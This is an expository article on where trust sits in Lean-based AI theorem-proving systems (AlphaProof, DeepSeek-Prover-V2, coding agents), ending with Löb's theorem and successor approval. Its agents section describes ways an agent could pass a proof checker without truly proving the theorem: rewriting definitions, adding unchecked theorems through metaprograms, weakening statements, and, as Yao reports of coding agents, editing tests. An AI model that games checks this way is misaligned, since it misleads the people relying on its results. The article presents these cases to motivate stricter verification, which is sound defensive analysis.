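# Where trust sits in language-model theorem-proving systems

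## How Lean checks a proof written by a language model

Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean Language Reference, its goal is to combine the trust that comes from a small logical core with the convenience of automated tools. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, holds hundreds of thousands of theorems, and that Amazon Web Services has used a Lean specification in verifying Cedar, its open-source language for access rules.

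Language models now write Lean proofs as well. Systems such as AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover, and coding agents that work on Lean files, use a neural model to propose proofs and a separate program to accept or reject them. The model, together with any search that runs around it, is the *generator*. The separate program is Lean's *kernel*, which checks a fully spelled-out proof against the rules of Lean's logic. A language model can write a fluent argument for a false claim, and a human referee can miss the flaw in a long proof. If the kernel checks the proof instead, it should not matter how unreliable the generator is. Whether that is right depends on the other steps between the model's text and the verdict that the theorem is proved.

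### What it means to trust a component

For proof checking, the useful sense of "trust" is dependence rather than confidence. A component is *trusted* for a claim if its failure could lead people to accept that claim when it is false. A component whose failure can only waste time is not trusted, however well or badly it works. The trusted components together form the *trusted base*, which is better the smaller it is.

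Security engineers already use the word "trust" this way. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* concerns cases in which a stranger supplies a program along with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient has no reason to believe the stranger and relies on the checker instead, so a bug in the checker can open a security hole in the larger system. A language model that submits proofs is in the same position as the stranger.

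People can rely on a component for one claim and not for another. For example, Lean's compiler turns Lean programs into executables. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who want to write their own checkers, explains that someone who believes a theorem about a program does not rely on the compiler unless they also expect the compiled program to behave as the theorem describes.

### Propositions as types, proofs as terms

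Lean's logic is a type theory. Every expression has a type, as in many programming languages: 3 has the type `Nat` of natural numbers, which Lean users write as `3 : Nat`. In Lean a proposition is itself a type, and the things that have that type are its proofs. So `t : p` reads "t is a proof of p", and to prove p is to write down some term t of type p. Implication turns into a function: a proof of `p → q` takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. A small example from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs*, a tutorial chapter, is the proposition `p → q → p`, or "if p, then if q, then p". Its proof is

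```
fun hp => fun hq => hp
```

This function takes a proof `hp` of p, then a proof `hq` of q, and returns `hp`. The kernel checks a fully explicit object of this kind, called a *proof term*.

Checking a proof is then type checking, which a compiler also does when it rejects code that adds a number to a piece of text. The checker mechanically works out the type of each part of the term from the types of its smaller parts and compares the type of the whole with the proposition. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a ten-thousand-line proof found by search counts as much as an elegant one.

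Finding a proof term is harder than checking one. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, observe that whether a statement is provable is undecidable, while whether a given term proves it is decidable. "Undecidable" means that no program can correctly answer, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Alan Turing showed this for predicate logic, the basic logic of "and", "not" and "for all". Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, concludes that one cannot calculate from the length of a provable statement a bound that its shortest proof will always fall under. If one could, a program could check every candidate up to that bound and so decide provability, which contradicts Turing's result. Barendregt adds that the statements whose proofs exceed a given bound need not be interesting.

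Lean falls short of this ideal in one respect, which is that its type checker can run forever on inputs crafted to make it do so, as the Lean developers acknowledge in the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*. This can waste time, but it doesn't make Lean less trustworthy under the definition above, because a check that never ends doesn't accept any proof.

### One theorem from source text to record

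A very small theorem passes through the same stages as a large one. Here is the statement that if a equals b, then b equals a, with a proof:

```
theorem eq_flip (α : Type) (a b : α) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  rw [h]
```

Everything before `:=` is the *formal statement*: for any type α, any a and b of that type, and any proof `h` that a = b, it follows that b = a. Everything after it is the proof. Often a person supplies the statement and the generator writes the proof.

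Lean first parses the characters into a syntax tree and expands macros, which are abbreviations for longer syntax. Users can change both steps. Any command in a file can introduce new notation, which Lean uses when it reads the next command. An error at this stage can therefore make a familiar-looking line state a different proposition. If an imported file had given the sign `=` another meaning, `eq_flip` would look the same but state something different.

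The *elaborator* is the part of Lean that turns this readable text into fully explicit terms. It expands `a = b` to `@Eq α a b` and assembles the whole statement into a single type, `∀ (α : Type) (a b : α), a = b → b = a`. It also processes the proof. If the elaborator garbled the conclusion and produced `a = b → a = b`, `rw [h]` would still prove it and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but a reader of the source would wrongly believe that `a = b → b = a` had been proved. If it garbled the proof instead, the proof would no longer fit the statement, and the kernel would reject it. Someone who reads only the source therefore has to trust the elaborator to translate the statement correctly, but not the proof.

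The line `rw [h]` is a *tactic*, a command that builds part of a proof term automatically. This one rewrites the goal with the equation `h`. It replaces a by b in `b = a`, which leaves `b = b`, and that holds because everything equals itself. Along the way it assembles a term. The term it builds is rather wordy, and a shorter one for the same theorem is easier to follow:

```
fun α a b h => Eq.rec (motive := fun x _ => x = a) (Eq.refl a) h
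```

By `Eq.rec`, Lean's basic rule for equality, whatever is true of a is also true of anything equal to a. The `motive` specifies the property, here "x = a", where x is a placeholder. Replacing x with a gives a = a, which `Eq.refl a` proves. Since `h` proves a = b, x can also be replaced with b, giving a proof of b = a.

A faulty Lean tactic produces either no term or a wrong one, which the kernel rejects, so only time is lost. Tactics are outside the trusted base because they have to deliver a term for the kernel to check, and the Lean Language Reference gives this as the reason why bugs in tactics do not threaten the system's soundness. Barendregt describes a case without this protection. The developers of software for driverless metro trains in Paris needed proofs of about 25,000 propositions, and they strengthened their theorem prover by adding derivation rules. These rules were part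 of the trusted base, and without special care, 2 to 5 per cent of them were flawed and led to incorrect statements.

The kernel receives the statement and the term. After checking that the name is new and the statement is a type, it works out the term's type and tests whether that type is *definitionally equal* to the statement. Roughly, two expressions are definitionally equal if they reduce to the same expression when the kernel unfolds definitions and carries out computations. In the term above, `Eq.refl a` has type a = a, which matches what the motive computes to with a in the blank, and `h` has type a = b, as the rule requires. The whole term therefore has the type of the motive with b in the blank, which computes to b = a, as the statement requires. If the generator had produced `fun α a b h => h` instead, the kernel would have rejected the term even though the theorem is true, because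 `h` has type a = b and the statement requires b = a.

An error in the kernel does far more damage. Suppose the kernel ignored the order of the two sides of a relation. This would be harmless for `eq_flip`, because equality is symmetric. But the same kernel would accept `fun h => h` as a proof that a ≤ b implies b ≤ a. Then 1 ≤ 0 would follow from 0 ≤ 1, and in Lean's logic a single contradiction proves every statement. Every theorem therefore depends on the kernel, which the Lean developers keep small. It does not fill in details that a proof's author omitted, and it has no separate test for whether recursive definitions terminate. The elaborator has to settle these matters beforehand, in a form the kernel can check.

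Once the kernel has accepted the term, Lean records `eq_flip` in its *environment*, the table of everything declared so far, and later proofs can cite the theorem by name. Lean saves the new entries to disk when it finishes the file. The kernel normally checks each entry before Lean adds it to the table. However, users can write *metaprograms*, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can change how Lean reads the file or what it sends to the kernel. A metaprogram can also add an unchecked entry. This is serious because the entry looks like any other theorem, so the Lean developers supply a tool that runs the saved entries through the kernel again.

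### The de Bruijn criterion

This division of labour is about forty-five years older than Lean. In 1968 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived Automath, a language for mathematics that a computer could check. *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath* (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022) calls it the first theorem prover that actually worked. As a test, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath, following Landau in every detail. Automath also inspired the calculus of constructions, and Lean's kernel implements a version of that theory.

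A program that checks proofs may itself contain mistakes, so de Bruijn wanted it to be very small. According to Barendregt, the requirement is that a human should be able to verify the checker's code by hand. Barendregt and Wiedijk instead say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small program can independently check its proofs. A sceptic can then write a checker, or borrow one from somebody reliable, and run the proof through it. Both versions are achievable only because the rules that each step must obey fit on a couple of pages, even when the proof runs to megabytes.

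In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) reports a remark by J Moore about NQTHM, also known as the Boyer-Moore prover. Moore said that for a long time the program's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them than to read the code.

*The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes a rival design that keeps no proof objects. Proof objects used up the scarce memory of early machines, so Robin Milner had his Edinburgh LCF system perform each step of a proof and then discard it. The programming language guaranteed that only the rules of the logic could produce an object of the type "theorem". Paulson defends this approach but grants that a sceptic must trust the system's kernel, since no proof object remains for anyone else to check. A recipient could run the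 original script again, but only on the same system. Lean does produce a proof object, which seems well worth the memory when the proof comes from a source that nobody trusts.

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* (1991), de Bruijn wrote that the hardware, operating system and compiler would also need inspection, and that he did not see how anyone could reach an absolute guarantee. He still thought computers were better than humans at mechanical checking in every respect. He compared an automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a proof checker to a student, who has to follow whatever the professor presents. A language model that generates proofs fits the professor's role well, though it is wrong much more often.

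### Why a bad generator cannot make a false theorem pass by itself

A language model can affect the verdict only through the text it submits. If that text produces a term of the wrong type, the kernel rejects the term, whatever the model's size or confidence. Tan notes that Goedel-Prover, an open-source system, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. Over that many attempts, a human referee who overlooked one error in ten thousand could well accept a wrong proof. A correct kernel rejects a wrong term every time, so extra attempts only improve the odds of finding a right one. If the checking procedure has a gap, however, extra attempts also make it more likely that a wrong proof will get through.

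Gaps are a practical worry because a Lean file is a program, and parts of it run before the kernel has checked anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes and bugs, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution whether or not the model intends anything. The assurance in ammkrn's guide that tactics and metaprograms need no trust holds only for proofs that someone exports from Lean and checks separately. For a proof that stays inside Lean, users also rely on the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the system outside the kernel.

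Even when the check is perfect, a person still has to judge what the theorem means. Pollack separates this task from checking whether a text is a proof in the formal system, which a machine can do. He argues that no machine can judge the meaning, because that requires comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. He also points out that a person can do this by reading only the statement, the assumptions, and the definitions the statement depends on, without reading the proof. This saves a lot of reading when a model generates thousands of lines of proof.

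A bad generator, then, cannot make a false theorem pass, provided that four conditions hold:

1. The acceptance test really runs the kernel on the intended theorem. The *acceptance test* is the whole procedure that marks a submission as passed, including compilation, any filters, the axiom checks and the kernel. If it only looks for the absence of error messages, or lets the submission replace the statement, a pass may have little to do with the kernel.
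2. The axioms that the proof uses are acceptable. An axiom is a statement that Lean adopts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, but any file can declare more, and an axiom that contradicts the others makes everything provable, 1 = 0 included.
3. The kernel is correct. This covers the logic it implements, the code that implements it and, strictly speaking, the machine on which the code runs.
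4. The formal statement means what its author intended. Where the two differ there is a *specification mismatch*, and the kernel cannot detect it, because the intended claim is not among its inputs. Paulson regards this as the most important concern that remains once a system has fully checked a proof: if the definitions and statements are wrong, the proofs mean nothing.

Developers also use the acceptance test in *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and is then adjusted to make the rewarded ones more likely. For theorem proving, they sample proofs from the generator, run the acceptance test on each, and reward the ones that pass. Tan considers proof checkers an ideal source of reward because their verdicts are binary, automatic and deterministic.

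## What AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover and Lean coding agents each rely on

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with rewards of this kind, and DeepSeek did the same with DeepSeek-Prover-V2. More recently, teams have given general-purpose language models Lean tools without training them on proofs. Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this shift. These designs find proofs in very different ways, but how much of the Lean code the generator may write matters more for deciding whether to believe a result. It may write one tactic at a time, a whole proof, or a whole project with its definitions.

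### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the learning algorithm DeepMind had earlier used for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind announced the system in July 2024 and published its method in *Nature* in November 2025.

People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind first had to make training problems. It fine-tuned Gemini, its general-purpose model, to translate informal problems into formal statements, a process called *autoformalization*. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports an input of about one million informal problems. A Nature Asia press release (2025) puts the output at about 80 million formal statements.

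AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements by search, which Chen and Jiang (2026) describe in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. Lean holds a *proof state*, which lists the goals that remain and the facts available for proving them. A neural network takes the proof state as input, proposes tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. The search runs each proposed tactic in Lean and discards any that fail. When a tactic works, Lean returns a new proof state, and the search either continues from there or goes back to an earlier state that looks more promising. Some tactics split a goal into several. To prove "P and Q", for example, AlphaProof has to prove both, and it starts with whichever one the network rates as harder, because the length of the whole proof depends on the longer branch.

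The network trained first on code and mathematical text, then on the individual steps of human-written Mathlib proofs, and finally by reinforcement learning on the translated problems. Every proof or disproof that AlphaProof found became new training data. A scheduling program favoured statements that AlphaProof had not yet solved or solved only some of the time, and it gave extra search to those that AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to solve.

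If AlphaProof still couldn't solve a problem, it could continue training with that problem as the target. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and versions with slightly different assumptions. AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the original together, sometimes for days.

None of these parts is trusted. If the network proposes a useless tactic, Lean rejects it or the search reaches a dead end. If the network misjudges how hard a goal is, the search explores the wrong branches. If a variant is false, AlphaProof disproves it or reaches no result. These failures only waste computing time. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a ByteDance paper about a rival system, puts AlphaProof's computing time at roughly 500 TPU-days per problem on one benchmark, where a TPU is one of Google's chips for neural networks.

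Lean's tactics are untrusted, so a change to one can break a proof but cannot get a false theorem past the kernel. Timothy Chow got an error when he copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into Lean. He reported it in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread that Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team started. Another reader, Alex Meiburg, replied that `field_simp`, the tactic on the failing line, had changed substantially. Running the proof again requires the Lean version that AlphaProof used.

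The software that connects the search to Lean needs more care, because it tracks which goals remain and reports when none are left. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe an open system whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Their software communicates with Lean through Lean REPL, which they found accepted some invalid proofs, so they now export every proof as standalone Lean code and verify it again. This second check keeps the connecting software out of the trusted base, so a fault there only wastes time.

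### Who translated the Olympiad problems

AlphaProof became known for solving three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Two were in algebra and one was in number theory, and they included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system for geometry, solved a fourth problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave the combined solutions 28 of 42 points, one short of the threshold for a gold medal. This score is only loosely comparable with students' scores, since students get two sessions of four and a half hours and the systems took up to three days on some problems.

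People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof attempted them. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes these translators as experts. DeepMind had used a language model to translate the training problems but, with good reason, did not do the same for the contest problems.

Suppose the informal problem is to prove that the square of every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. If the translator forgets the word "odd", the formal statement is false, because 2² = 4. AlphaProof can disprove it, the kernel checks the disproof, and the network learns from correct mathematics. If the translator writes "some odd number", the statement is true and the number 1 proves it, so the network gets an unintended easy exercise. Chen and Jiang point out that the translations did not have to be fully accurate, because even a distorted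 one is a new proposition that Lean can check. Too many trivial exercises would make training less efficient, but they would not lead anyone to a false belief, because nobody claims that AlphaProof solved the original training problems.

The claim that AlphaProof solved an IMO problem relies on the people who translated the six contest problems into Lean. If a translator had written "some odd number" instead of "every odd number", AlphaProof could have offered the number 1, and the kernel would have accepted the proof while the real problem remained unsolved. People can check six translations carefully, which they can't do for the 80 million training problems. The claim doesn't depend on the accuracy of those training problems, or of the variants that AlphaProof practises on during a contest, because the final proof has to be of the contest problem itself.

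A language model did supply one part of the contest statements, the candidate answers. Four of the six problems asked contestants to find something, such as all functions with a certain property. A Lean theorem has to include the answer, so someone must supply a candidate before the proof can start. A reader in Wieser's thread quotes the *Nature* paper as saying that Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Python code as it worked, produced hundreds of candidates. For one problem about pairs of numbers, the resulting theorem says that (1, 1) is the only solution. A wrong candidate makes the theorem false, so AlphaProof can't prove it and the attempt only wastes effort. But a candidate that merely repeats the question, such as "the solutions are all the pairs with the required property", would make the theorem true and easy to prove without answering the question. A person therefore has to check the form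 of the answer, which is quick for (1, 1).

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 grew out of a division of labour between two models. As Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, they first prompted DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, to think a problem through in ordinary language and to write an outline of the proof in Lean. For the theorem about odd squares, such an outline could look like this:

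```
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 1) : n ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  have h1 : ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1 := by sorry
  have h2 : ∀ k : Nat, (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by sorry
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h1
  rw [hk]
  exact h2 k
```

Here `%` gives the remainder after division, `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `sorry` is a placeholder that lets Lean continue past a gap with a warning. The gaps in DeepSeek-V3's output were deliberate, because general-purpose models had difficulty writing complete Lean proofs. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters then tried to prove each gap as a separate theorem, using the earlier claims as premises. The proof was complete once every gap was filled.

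The outline can go wrong in two ways. DeepSeek-V3 could write a false claim, such as a remainder of 3 instead of 1 in `h2`, in which case `h2` has no proof and its gap stays open. Or the claims could be true but not enough to prove the theorem, in which case Lean rejects the last lines. Either way the theorem stays unproved, so neither the planner nor the model that fills the gaps is part of the trusted base. The acceptance test must check for any remaining `sorry`, because Lean compiles the outline above without an error.

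Ren and colleagues used these assembled proofs as training data. They picked problems that the 7-billion-parameter model could not solve in one go, but for which it could fill every gap in the proof. They joined each complete proof to DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning, which gave them hundreds of examples containing both the planning and the proof. They collected more proofs in rounds. In each round, the current best model attempted problems it had not yet solved, and they added the proofs that Lean accepted to the training set. They trained the final 671-billion-parameter model on both collections.

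In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, each round sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs in total, far too many for anyone to read. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. Early in training, Ren and colleagues also penalized proofs that left out the planned intermediate claims. This penalty affects how a proof is organized, not whether the theorem is true. The pass-or-fail reward depends entirely on the acceptance test, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 produced some invalid proofs that its test accepted.

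When DeepSeek released the model in 2025, its scores were the best published for a system of this kind. On miniF2F, a benchmark of competition and textbook problems, it proved 82.4 per cent of the 244 test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9 per cent with 8,192. On PutnamBench, which draws on a harder contest for university students, it solved 49 of 658 problems. Later systems have scored higher on both benchmarks. Kripner and Straka describe miniF2F as saturated and cite 99.6 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-Prover. Seed-Prover 1.5, its successor, solved 88 per cent of PutnamBench, against 56 per cent for AlphaProof.

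These percentages depend on the people who wrote the benchmarks, who had no part in building the model. Ren and colleagues used a corrected version of miniF2F and then made three more corrections, one in the test set. If a model proves a benchmark statement that misstates the original competition problem, the formal statement is still a theorem, but the claim that the model solved the original problem is false.

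### Agents that edit whole Lean projects

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs Lean and other tools, reads the output, and repeats this until it finishes or uses up its budget. Teams tested several such systems on the December 2025 Putnam competition, an annual twelve-problem contest for undergraduates in North America.

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5 specifically to work this way. It proves one lemma at a time and stores each one for later use once Lean has compiled it. It can also search Mathlib and run Python. In training, it received a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean verified and −1 otherwise. For harder problems, ByteDance added a model that writes a proof in ordinary language and another that turns this proof into a Lean outline with at least three lemmas. If the prover finds that a lemma is false, the outline model revises the outline.

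Lean alone can't provide the reward for training the outline model, because Lean can't check whether an outline is good. ByteDance therefore added a language model as a judge, which rejects outlines with false lemmas and scores the rest partly on whether the lemmas are easier than the original problem. The judge may well make mistakes, but they don't affect the correctness of the final theorem, because every lemma still needs a Lean proof. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems within nine hours.

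*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) solved all 12 problems with no model trained for the purpose. It runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and connects it to Lean, theorem search and other language models. One of the tools uses Gemini to write an informal proof and then check it three times. The agent solved 4 problems without this tool and 11 with it. For the twelfth, the agent gave the hardest lemma to a separate copy of itself, which worked with a short context. The budget was about $1,000 for this problem and about $50 for most of the others.

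The increase from 4 to 11 shows how useful an unreliable component can be. Gemini's informal proofs may contain errors, and its checks may miss them, but neither affects the truth of the theorem because the agent still has to turn the argument into Lean. A team can keep adding such components without enlarging the trusted base, as long as none of them determines whether a proof is accepted.

AxiomProver, a closed system from the company Axiom Math that runs several agents together, also solved all 12 problems. *LEAP* (2026) reports that its own system, LEAP, later did the same. It gives total running times of 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, though the systems use different models and settings. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, combines a trained proof search with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems. *LEAP*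 reports that Aristotle solved 9 Putnam problems, while Liu and colleagues report 10.

Agreement between these systems is weak evidence that the Putnam problems were translated correctly, because Liu and colleagues took their formal statements from Seed-Prover 1.5. If one of those statements mistranslated a problem, both systems could prove the wrong theorem, and the kernel would accept both proofs.

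Other agents work on larger projects. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Leanstral, from the French company Mistral, as an open-source agent for research-level formalization. Mistral released version 1.5 in 2026 (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). Ju and colleagues also report that Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the prize-winning proofs about the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. In software, Yao gave models a written specification and asked for both a program and a Lean proof that the program meets it. GPT-5.4, run as an agent with up to 50 model calls per task, succeeded on 95.0 per cent of 423 specifications.

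### Why agents need a stricter acceptance test

When a model may only fill in a proof, the testing program supplies the imports, definitions and theorem statement, and inserts the model's text after `:=`. The model can't change the theorem statement as long as the program ensures that the inserted text is only a proof. The acceptance test then has to look for gaps in the proof, check the axioms and run the kernel. Even a proof can contain code that runs while Lean processes it, so the last check should happen where that code can't interfere.

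An agent with access to the whole project can change more than the proof, including the definitions that the theorem uses. Suppose the task is to prove that a sorting program works, and the theorem is that `IsSorted` holds for every list the program returns. `IsSorted` is defined in one of the project's files. If the agent rewrites that definition so that every list counts as sorted, the text of the theorem stays the same and the proof becomes trivial. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true under the new definition. To detect the change, the acceptance test has to compare the definition with a copy that the agent could not edit.

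An imported file can create the same problem less visibly by redefining a symbol while leaving the theorem's text unchanged. The test therefore has to compare the statements after the elaborator has expanded them, along with every definition they rely on. Metaprograms can also add unchecked theorems, so the test has to run the saved theorems through the kernel again in a separate process.

An agent can do these things without intending to cheat. Yao notes that coding agents sometimes change the tests they are supposed to pass, or write code that handles only the tested cases. An agent trying to make a Lean project compile can take similar shortcuts, and reinforcement learning would reward them if they passed the acceptance test.

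Sometimes the user needs the agent to change a statement. Liu and colleagues worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalize a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in analysis. Two human experts and the agent produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks, and the agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own. It could also correct false statements. In one lemma about spaces of dimension zero, it added the assumption that a number β is 0, because the inequality fails otherwise.

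Such a repair is useful and safe for a lemma in the middle of a proof, because any later theorem that uses the lemma must first show that β is 0, and the kernel checks this. It is risky for the final theorem, because the kernel would accept the weaker version, and a reader who remembered the original would believe that the agent had proved more than it had.

Reading only the final statement and the definitions behind it, as Pollack suggests, can still be a lot of work. The main theorem of the Brascamp–Lieb project mentions `locRegDatum`, `IsMetricPercep` and other specialized notions, and a reader has to look these up, and any definitions they depend on, to know what the theorem claims. A typical competition problem requires much less looking up because it uses standard notions that Mathlib already defines.

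Ju and colleagues write that once a proof compiles, a person only has to do this reading. That is too optimistic for an agent that controls the project files, because compilation alone doesn't rule out the changes described above. When their own agent, Archon, formalized the solution to an open problem in algebra from 2014, they also ran the result through Comparator, the Lean developers' tool that re-checks an untrusted proof against a trusted copy of the statement. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) notes that the Lean developers also built a public benchmark, Lean Eval, on Comparator.

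Comparator needs a trusted copy of the theorem statement to compare with the agent's version. For a competition problem, someone writes that copy before the agent starts. When people and an agent develop the definitions together, the people have to review the final statement and its definitions and adopt them as the trusted copy. Until they do, a successful comparison only shows that the agent's theorem matches a text that nobody has reviewed.

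The parts of the three designs compare as follows, sorted by what happens if they fail.

| Component | AlphaProof | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Lean agents | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of training problems | Fine-tuned Gemini | Machine-translated problems and public collections | Seed-Prover 1.5: public collections and formalized textbooks; Numina-Lean-Agent: no training on proofs | Only lost effort |
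| Informal plan | None; the search works tactic by tactic | DeepSeek-V3 in the data pipeline, later the final model | One or more language models | Only lost effort |
| Proof writing | Neural network and tree search | 7-billion-parameter model for the gaps, later the final model | The agent and its helpers | Only lost effort |
| Formal statement of the target problem | Human experts (IMO 2024) | Benchmark authors | Putnam 2025: the same statements for Seed-Prover 1.5 and Numina-Lean-Agent; larger projects: people, sometimes with the agent | Wrong problem solved |
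| Definitions used in that statement | Mathlib and the translators | Mathlib and the benchmark authors | Mathlib and project files, which the agent may be able to edit | Wrong problem solved |
| Acceptance test | Must re-check the assembled proof as a whole | Must catch leftover gaps | Must also compare the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy | False theorem accepted, or wrong problem solved |
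| Axioms and kernel | Lean | Lean | Lean | False theorem accepted |

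## Whether training on accepted proofs is a form of self-trust

AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both learned partly from proofs they had written and Lean had accepted. This looks circular, because each model's output trains the next version, which then writes the next batch of proofs. A well-known result in logic about this kind of circularity is that a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. In the 2010s, some AI researchers argued that this result is an obstacle for machines that build their own successors.

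The training loop avoids the obstacle because it never uses the principle the result is about. Seeing why requires the exact statement of that principle.

### The reflection principle

Let S be a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the natural numbers) and Lean's logic are examples. Proofs in S are finite strings of symbols, so one can number them and turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. If S includes arithmetic, it can therefore express the sentence "there is a proof of P in S", which logicians write as □P.

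P and □P are different sentences. P might be about prime numbers, while □P is about strings of symbols. The *reflection principle* connects the two:

□P → P, for every sentence P.

A reasoner has *self-trust*, in the exact sense, if it accepts that whenever its own proof system proves a statement, that statement is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines trust between two systems in the same way. One system trusts another about a statement if it proves that the statement is true whenever the other system proves it. Self-trust is the case where the two systems are the same.

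A system S with self-trust could take shortcuts. Suppose a general argument shows that S must contain a proof of P, but nobody has written that proof out. S could conclude P at once if it had the reflection principle, but otherwise someone would still have to produce the proof.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Kurt Gödel had already shown that a sentence stating its own *un*provability has no proof in Peano arithmetic, and is therefore true. Martin Löb answered Henkin three years later. The sentence is provable, and this follows from a more general theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states and proves:

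If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

Nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But if Peano arithmetic could prove the modest-sounding claim "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the conjecture itself.

The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If S proves P, then S proves □P. Given an actual proof, S can confirm by calculation that it is one.
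- (b) S proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If an implication and its premise both have proofs, so does its conclusion.
- (c) S proves □P → □□P. This is fact (a) again, but now as a theorem of S.

It also uses a lemma of Gödel's, which for any P supplies a sentence B that S proves equivalent to "□B → P". Now assume that S proves □P → P. Then S proves each of the following:

1. B → (□B → P), by the choice of B.
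2. □B → □(□B → P), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □B → (□□B → □P), from line 2 by (b).
4. □B → □□B, by (c).
5. □B → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □B → P, from line 5 and the assumption □P → P.
7. B, from line 6, because B is equivalent to □B → P.
8. □B, from line 7 by (a).
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The assumption enters only at line 6, and nothing in the argument depends on what P is about.

Let P be the false sentence 0 = 1. The principle □P → P then means that S does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also cannot prove the reflection principle for every sentence, but only for sentences it already proves, where the principle adds nothing.

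The principle is still true, since everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers. A stronger system such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove this, but the same difficulty arises for ZFC's own theorems.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms, and can even prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could prove that every finite set is consistent. But it has shown only that every finite set is *provably* consistent, and it would need the reflection principle to conclude that every finite set is in fact consistent.

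Provability logic, which studies the operator □, therefore leaves □P → P out of its axioms. Its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem written as a formula, □(□P → P) → □P. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that this logic captures everything that Peano arithmetic can prove about its own provability and that can be expressed with only □ and basic connectives such as "and" and "not".

### An agent that has to approve its successor

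Suppose a program runs a dam and may open a gate only after proving in a system S that the town downstream will stay dry. The program could build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses S, but it must first prove that the successor will never flood the town.

It can prove that the successor opens a gate only when S proves the opening safe. What it needs is that the opening *is* safe. For each possible opening b, this requires

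□Safe(b) → Safe(b),

which is an instance of the reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove it only for openings that it can already prove safe without the successor. It would have to settle in advance every decision that it wanted to delegate.

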